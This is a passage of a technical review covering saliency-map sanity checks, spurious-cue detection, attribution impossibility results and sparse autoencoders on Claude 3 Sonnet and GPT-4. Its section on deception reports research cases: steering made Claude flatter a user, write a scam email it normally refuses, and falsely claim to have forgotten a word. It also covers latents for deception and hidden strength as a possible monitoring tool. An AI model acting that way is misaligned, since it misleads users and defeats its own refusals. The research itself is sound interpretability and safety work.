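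But this result doesn't settle the matter in favour of Guided Backpropagation. Blurring changes a clear sky very little and a detailed area a lot, so an edge detector might also do well. Binder and colleagues concede that covering parts of an image is also an imperfect test, because it produces unnatural inputs. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to the weights at all. A map that passes this check may still be unable to reveal a flaw in a model.

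### Repaired tests and current practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. First, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomised the network from the bottom up. The averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had helped the gradients before. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18 and from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the original differences.

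The second repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map $e$ into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ from the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and measures how much the entropy rises when the network becomes completely random, which gives a new map $\hat{e}$:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If the scores fill four bins evenly before randomisation and eight bins afterwards, $\hat{q}$ is 0.5. The rationale is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this test, reversing the original result. That reversal depends on accepting disorder as the right measure. A gradient map that is already noisy for a trained network has little room to become more disordered, so the new test may penalise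 the noise that the old one rewarded.

None of the ten methods did consistently best across networks and datasets, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten scored poorly in absolute terms. They all passed by the yes-or-no standard, since every method's maps changed at least somewhat. The repaired tests are not very reliable either. Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test gave stable results after a small disturbance and different results after a large one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original and repaired versions all scored between about 0.5 and 0.75. On some tasks, a map of random numbers ranked above established methods such as Grad-CAM, though by small margins.

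Despite these objections, the top-down test has become a routine check for new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses it on wavelet-based maps, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it on a network designed to be easier to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the original tests to networks that both locate and name objects.

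Other researchers now rely mainly on different measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares its new methods with older ones on faithfulness, robustness and the ability to locate objects. It uses Quantus, a software library that includes the repaired randomisation tests, but its main comparison doesn't include a randomisation score. Guided Backpropagation, with the layer chosen to suit it, is one of the stronger rivals. On a measure of whether a map's highest score falls on the object, it gets 0.88, against 0.80 for integrated gradients and 0.46 for random maps. A method that partly restores the image could well score highly on this measure without being faithful. On selectivity, a faithfulness measure where lower values are better, random maps surprisingly do better than integrated gradients, scoring 3.57 against 4.84.

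Because so many measures conflict, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind each map. It treats failed sanity checks as one of several problems caused by choices users rarely see, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. One of them is the baseline input. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognised a panther by its black fur.

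## Can a saliency map expose a model that uses the wrong cue?

People most want saliency maps to catch models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons, but even a map that changes with the network's weights may fail to do this. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read faint expressions on the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it. Such a model does well on ordinary tests as long as the test images contain the same misleading cue.

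*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case of a saliency map exposing a wrong cue. It compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind of classifier that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately. Maps made with LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags, since people rarely look through such a collection in full.

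The team then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are the real evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, but the researchers used the map to find the tag, a cue they had not suspected.

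Inspecting maps one by one can miss faults. The network had a fault of its own, which the researchers didn't notice when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups maps with similar patterns. In one group of aeroplane photographs, the maps highlighted the padding added to make the images square. The padding in aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

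In the other famous case, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that hides parts of an image, records how the output changes and fits a weighted sum to the results. After seeing the explanations, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

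That is a large change, but nearly half of the students had thought of snow without help. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

### Planting a false cue

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with more methods. The researchers pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could then sort empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gives all the weight to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on structural similarity (SSIM), where unrelated noise scores close to zero. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below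 0.1.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With maps from the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps therefore helped somewhat when the wrong cue was the background, which filled most of the frame.

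A wrong cue is much easier to find when the tester knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To recreate this, they trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it switch to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

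When the researchers gave the faulty models X-rays of hands with the tag, the maps mostly highlighted the tag. Their similarity to the ideal map was about 0.66 for the gradient-based methods and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the sanity checks. No method reliably revealed the blur. A blurred background has no distinct shape for a map to pick out, and a map shows only which regions matter, not what about them matters.

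In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, the researchers warned one group about possible false cues and left the other uninformed. The median willingness to recommend the model, again from 1 to 5, was as follows:

| Explanation shown | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
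| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". It was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and it did so only after they had been warned. SmoothGrad lowered the uninformed group's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using the model. With SmoothGrad maps, the warned group also gave the faulty model a median of 3, and it gave the sound model a 4.

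Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They objected to measuring this with SSIM, showing that random noise scored 0.965 against an ideal map in one of their tests. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and made maps with integrated gradients. They then trained a classifier, in place of a human viewer, to tell the two groups apart from the maps. On simple pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time about models it had never seen. It succeeded even with pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes, where people see nothing suspicious in the maps. On flat shapes it was right between 72 and 83 per cent of the time.

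This is good evidence that a hidden cue leaves traces in the maps. But the classifier learned to recognise those traces from dozens of models known to rely on that cue. The engineer in the hospital has one model and no examples of the fault, so she couldn't train such a classifier without already suspecting the tag.

### Maps that highlight a harmless watermark

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments also produced false alarms. When they gave X-rays with the tag to models that ignored it, the saliency maps still resembled the ideal map of a faulty model, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61 for hand X-rays. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model.

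Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied this problem with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the animal. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped to predict the animal.

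The researchers then put the watermark on test images and made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network was trained on. Without the watermark, the same area got roughly average importance. The presence of a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been informative or evenly spread in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without any watermarks.

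Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps respond mainly to visually striking parts of the image, and a further test supports this conclusion. The researchers reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels got high numbers, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But one version of LRP and a SHAP-based method now gave the watermarked area less importance than they gave the same area when it had no watermark.

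The researchers' stronger claim, that the maps are largely independent of the model, goes too far. A faithful map could highlight a watermark that doesn't help the network tell cats from dogs, because the network may still need to account for it. If the watermark brightens a patch of fur, for example, the network has to correct for that to judge the fur's real colour. A faithful map could also highlight an unfamiliar watermark because it confuses the network. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, and in the sanity checks the signs had changed much sooner than the sizes. However, it makes little difference to someone looking for a false cue whether the highlighting is unfaithful or merely ambiguous.

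Clark and colleagues suggest that the horse tag may have stood out for the same reason. But in the original study, the deep network's maps of the same photographs highlighted the horse and rider, so the tag's appearance alone did not determine the result. The two classifiers were of different kinds, which could also affect what the maps highlight. Either way, the finding about the tag doesn't depend on the map, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting and pasting the tag.

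### What a score cannot tell

Part of the trouble is that the scores answer a different question from the one users ask. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the scores $\Phi_j$ of all the features of an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output for $x$ and its average output for the baseline inputs $X$:

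$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The other property is linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, a widely used method that divides the same difference using a rule from game theory.

A model with a single feature $t$ is enough to show the problem. Let $t = 1$ for the input and $t = 0$ for the baseline input, and consider three models:

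$$f_A(t) = \min(2t,\, 1), \qquad f_B(t) = t, \qquad f_C(t) = \min(4t,\, 3 - 2t)$$

Each function gives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in all three. But if $t$ rises slightly above 1, $f_A$ stays the same, $f_B$ rises and $f_C$ falls. The score measures the total change in output from the baseline to the input, whereas the user wants to know how the output changes near the input. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes there, with values of 0, 1 and −2 respectively.

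The theorem generalises the example. Suppose a user wants to decide from a feature's score whether the model responds to changes in that feature near $x$. Take any rule for deciding. Its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly reports a response, and its specificity the chance that it correctly reports none, each for the model on which it does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

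No rule can guarantee better than a coin toss, which achieves ½ + ½. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks can compute. The same limit applies to judging whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, which matters to someone who wants to know how to get a loan.

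Like the theorem about feature visualisation, this one concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with random $a$, and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the functions. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images.

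The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel. Users care about whole tags and watermarks, and a map might be more reliable for those. But the theorem also covers groups of pixels, so a map isn't guaranteed to be reliable for tags either.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, one can vary its pixels many times, leave the rest of the image unchanged and record how much the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did a test of this kind when they cut and pasted parts of images. The test requires no theory of attribution, but the user must first have a cue in mind. A saliency map can suggest cues to test, and a false alarm then wastes only the time needed to run the test.

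### Deleting what a map highlights

Researchers often judge whole maps by a similar experiment called a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring regions first. Binder and colleagues did this by blurring them. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence against the fraction of the image removed, and lower is better. If confidence stays at 1 until a tenth of the image is gone and then drops to 0, the area is 0.1. If the drop comes when half the image is gone, the area is 0.5. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-scoring regions first, so a larger area is better.

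The result depends on what replaces the deleted parts. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They filled deleted patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculation. The table gives the areas for patches deleted in random order and for three of the methods they tested. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient over positions.

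| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The maps do much better than random deletion with attention masking, but no better with black patches. The patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so they probably disrupted the model wherever they appeared. The choice of filler mainly affects whether the maps seem to contain any information at all. Poolpol and colleagues stress that it also affects the ranking of methods, but in their results the same two methods always rank highest, and the differences between them are within the margin of error.

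Retraining is meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from the images, trained a new network on what remained and measured how much accuracy fell. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several methods scored close to a random ranking on this test. But the test measures a new network, which can learn from cues that the old one ignored. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on the horse tag, and a faithful map highlights only the tag. After the tag is deleted, a new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores badly. The colour that replaces the deleted pixels can also distort the result. If a map outlines each animal and every deleted pixel turns grey, the new network may recognise the animal from its grey silhouette.

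A deletion test measures whether the original model loses confidence on the altered images, while retraining measures whether the remaining pixels are enough to solve the task. The two tests can give different results for the same map without either being wrong, and neither measures whether a person could spot a false cue.

How well a saliency method performs can also depend on the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built detectors for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, and hoped that maps could serve as evidence when a seller or buyer appeals. They blurred the regions that the maps highlighted, and compared 15 methods with random maps. On an early detector, which called 96 of 100 partly AI-edited photographs real, no method beat the random maps, because a detector that hardly responds to an edit leaves nothing for a map to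 explain. On a better detector, 12 methods beat the random maps on edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM beat them on either kind of photograph, although Grad-CAM had been among the best methods on the MRI scans.

Here too, the filler affected the result. On the early detector, the team's own family of methods went from an advantage to a disadvantage when the researchers replaced the blur with a uniform average colour. They didn't repeat this check on the better detector, and they say that a map that beats random maps in one such test isn't necessarily a faithful explanation.

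Saliency maps did not reveal the most serious false cue in the project. The first version of the detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on new images, but all the real photographs were WebP files and all the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly been recognising the file format. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, like the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, so highlighting a region would not have identified them. The team's first repair converted only the generated images, which made the detector worse in practice. After retraining, it scored well on the converted files but gave typical generated images in their original format a 0.04 per cent probability of being fake. Applying the same final conversion to both classes largely fixed this.

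### Where maps have helped

Some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal an unknown cue comes from text. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers of newsgroup posts about religion, one of which they had improved by removing many words that were useful only in the original data. The unimproved classifier was more accurate on the original test (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on a separate collection of texts about religion (57.3 per cent against 69.0). Crowd workers saw up to six documents, with the six most influential words for each classifier, and had to choose the classifier that would do better in the real world. They were good at this, though they would have chosen wrongly if they had relied on the original test scores.

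In a further experiment, the workers marked words that the bad classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time in total, the classifier did much better on the separate collection. None of these workers knew the false cues in advance, but it is easy to see that some words have nothing to do with religion. A highlighted patch of an X-ray is much harder to judge, and the cue may be a property of the whole image.

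For images, saliency maps are most useful when the suspected cue is visible and confined to one place. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the maps for the class it might favour. A highlighted tag still needs a direct test, because models that don't use the wrong cue can produce similar maps. When nobody has a cue in mind, the best precedent is the aeroplane case, where clustering many maps revealed a cue that people had missed in individual maps.

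Maps can also help to find things in an image, which is a different task from explaining a decision. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, adapted Grad-CAM to small targets by combining layers with finer and coarser grids. On brain scans whose tumours cover only a few per cent of the image, the map's highest point fell on the tumour 71 per cent more often than with HiResCAM, the best of the older methods they compared. But even simple rules can score well on such measures. In Kuturin and colleagues' study, a plain blob in the centre of the frame overlapped with the edited regions about as well as the best map did. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also point out that a map can locate a tumour accurately without being faithful to the network. If the network judges a scan by the tissue around the tumour, a faithful map will highlight that tissue instead.

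## Sparse autoencoders: from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

A saliency map can highlight a patch of an X-ray without showing what about the patch mattered to the network. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to identify the concept the network responded to. Most research on them concerns language models, and two Anthropic studies made the method prominent. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to a very weak one-layer language model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were then using.

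### Rebuilding a vector from a few latents

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into one number per latent, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent uses one direction, $e_i$, to detect its concept and another, $d_i$, to write the concept back into the vector. If the offset $c_i$ is negative, the latent stays at zero on weak matches. The vector $b$ is the same for every input.

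The dictionary is normally much larger than the vector it rebuilds. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 units. With that many latents, countless combinations would produce the same vector, so the method only makes sense if few of them are active at once. The training loss therefore adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

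The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Each direction $d_i$ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

Take the three arrows at 120 degrees that explained superposition, let each $e_i$ equal $d_i$, and set $b$ and the offsets to zero. A feature on its own is still read correctly, so the autoencoder rebuilds $2d_2$ exactly. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, then

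$$x = d_1 + d_2: \qquad f = (\tfrac12,\, \tfrac12,\, 0), \qquad \hat{x} = \tfrac12 d_1 + \tfrac12 d_2$$

The right latents are active, but the decoder returns only half the vector because each arrow points partly against the other. A different encoder wouldn't remove this interference. To measure the first feature without interference, $e_1$ would need a dot product of 0 with both $d_2$ and $d_3$. But the three arrows add up to zero, so the dot product of $e_1$ with $d_1$ would also be 0.

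In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many more directions can be almost perpendicular. Training can also reduce interference by letting $e_i$ differ from $d_i$. Bricken and colleagues found that when latents had similar dictionary directions, their encoder directions tilted away from each other, which made the latents easier to tell apart. The researcher Neel Nanda, who repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, found that a latent's encoder and dictionary directions were typically about 60 degrees apart.

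The penalty also favours activations that are slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage. If one latent has to rebuild $2d_2$ and $\lambda$ is 0.2, an activation of $a$ gives a loss of $(2-a)^2 + 0.2a$, which is lowest at $a = 1.9$ rather than 2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how strong they are, and penalised only the first. This solved shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for similar accuracy. People who rated 342 latents from both kinds of autoencoder found them about equally interpretable, so more accurate reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to interpret.

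Later versions mostly change how the encoder picks its latents. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Matryoshka autoencoders train a small dictionary inside a larger one. Each dictionary must rebuild the vector on its own, which encourages the small one to keep general concepts.

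Researchers usually describe a sparse autoencoder with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Explained variance compares the reconstruction with the crude alternative of always answering with the average vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than the average. A low L0 and a high explained variance are desirable, but they don't guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely large dictionary could store a separate entry for every possible vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single latent but reveal nothing about how the network organises its concepts.

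### How a latent gets its label

Training produces a direction for each latent but no label, so researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages where the latent is active. A person or another language model can usually label the latent from the passages that activate it most strongly.

Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 write the labels from 49 short examples per latent. These included the strongest activations, weaker ones from the rest of the range, a few random passages, and passages where the words that usually activate the latent appear in other contexts. Each activation appeared as a whole number from 0 to 9.

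To compute the auto-interpretability score, they started a new conversation in which Claude received the label but none of the latent's activations. Claude then predicted the latent's activation on every token of 60 new examples, each nine tokens long, for a total of 540 predictions. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations, or zero if Claude predicts the same value everywhere.

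Latents scored clearly higher than units. In a smaller test by hand, one researcher rated latents and units without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for units, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. In another test, Claude used the labels to predict which tokens a latent or unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for units, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

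Gao and colleagues object that scores of this kind can reward labels that are too broad. In earlier work on units, one unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" still scored well. If most test passages don't contain the word, the broad label predicts them correctly. Bricken and colleagues' examples of familiar words in other contexts should catch some of these mistakes. But they can't show that a well-labelled latent reflects something the network learned, because latents from a network with shuffled weights can also score well.

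### Arabic script and three kinds of base64

The one-layer model was small enough for Bricken and colleagues to check some latents in detail. Of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million.

One latent responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. The share rises from 25 per cent at the weakest activations to 98 per cent at the strongest. None of the 512 units responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

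The researchers also tested how the latent affects the output. The model got worse at predicting Arabic text when they subtracted the latent from the layer's activations, and its output changed to match the label when they fixed the latent at its highest observed value. These tests are stronger evidence than the examples alone, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations and had no information about how they affect the output. If the latent merely summarised patterns in the text, there would be no particular reason to expect these effects.

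A second group of latents responds to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for all such strings, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious rule. The researchers decoded the strings and found that the third latent responded more to those that encoded ordinary text. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a linear probe for that distinction, but a method without labels can find it.

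One difficulty is that as the dictionary grows, a latent tends to split into several narrower ones. Even the word "the" can end up with more than a hundred latents for different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarises and a large one shows in more detail, but they allow that asking for the correct number may make no sense. As a partial check, they trained a second model from different random starting weights. The typical latent had a counterpart in the second model whose activations correlated with its own at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for units. The latents are therefore not just accidents of a single training run, though both models learned from the same text.

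Bricken and colleagues chose the examples partly because strings such as Arabic and DNA are easy to recognise automatically. They trusted no measure of quality more than human judgement, and wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". It was also unclear whether the method would work on a model people used.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three worked on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the latents were dead (never active across 10 million tokens), leaving about 12 million in use.

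The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on other landmarks and similar bridges. It was the most active latent on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. Pictures of the bridge activated it too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

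Other latents were more abstract. One was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in programs in three languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes, so the researchers concluded that it represents errors in code. Another was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function added them only by calling another function.

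To test what a latent does, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at a chosen value $v$ while the model was running. This is a form of steering, and it amounts to moving the activation vector along the latent's direction:

$$x' = x + \big(v - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Setting the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation led Claude to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up the code-error latent made Claude invent an error message for a correct program. Setting the same latent far below zero made it give a faulty program's output as if the fault were not there. When the addition latent was turned up, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 and explained that the function adds its inputs.

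The researchers labelled each latent by looking at where it was active, then changed its value in texts where it was inactive. The effects still matched the labels, which is good evidence that these directions carry the concepts. But a latent never reaches ten times its maximum in normal use, so setting it that high shows what the direction can do to the output and much less about its ordinary role.

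Removing a latent that is active at its natural strength is a better test of that. Given the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Claude continues with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

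These are the steps one would expect in the reasoning, but they would have been hard to find in a list of the most active latents, where the Lakers latent ranked only 70th. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the important latents represented only the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in other layers.

### Latents for deception and other dangers

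Templeton and colleagues were particularly interested in latents that might help make models safer. They found latents for security flaws in code, flattery, scam emails, secrecy, biological weapons, and hiding one's strength while waiting for the right moment. Many of these also affected the output. With the flattery latent set to five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. With the scam latent set to ten times its maximum, it wrote a fraudulent email it would normally have refused to write.

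In one case study, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, although it can't delete a word from a conversation. Just before it replied, a latent for inner conflict was active. Setting this latent to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. A latent for honesty had a similar effect. The researchers say they might not have thought to look for inner conflict in advance. A single prompt can't show whether the latent would warn of other false statements.

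The researchers hoped that such latents might eventually be used to tell reliably whether a model is lying, or to stop it from helping to make biological weapons. Interpretability might also serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that behaves well in training will still do so in use. This requires latents to keep their meaning in unfamiliar situations. The researchers were encouraged that the latents worked on images despite being trained on text, and that a latent for security flaws responded both to general discussions of such flaws and to faulty code. A dictionary trained on texts about deception might therefore recognise actual deception.

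Templeton and colleagues were much more careful about what they had already shown, writing that the study did not show that any latent was useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. A model that has learned about lies from novels and news reports will have latents for lying, whether or not it lies to users. When people asked Claude about itself, latents for ghosts and dangerous AI became active, but these could help it explain that it is neither a ghost nor a dangerous AI.

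The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rough guide, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active latents. The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour therefore can't conclude that the model lacks a concept just because the dictionary has no latent for it.

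A more basic problem is that nobody knows exactly what the training loss should be. Templeton and colleagues could measure how accuracy and sparsity improved with more computing power, but they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents explained the model better, which was their goal.

### GPT-4 and the public dictionaries

OpenAI published a large study a couple of weeks after Anthropic's. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They initialised each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and trained dead latents to reconstruct part of the remaining error. As a result, only 7 per cent of the latents were dead. Larger dictionaries generally did better on the team's tests, such as whether any single latent could detect a known property like sentiment or language. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same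 accuracy.

The study also gives an unusually clear idea of how much a sparse autoencoder leaves out. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The usual measure, called loss recovered, makes the same autoencoder look nearly perfect:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

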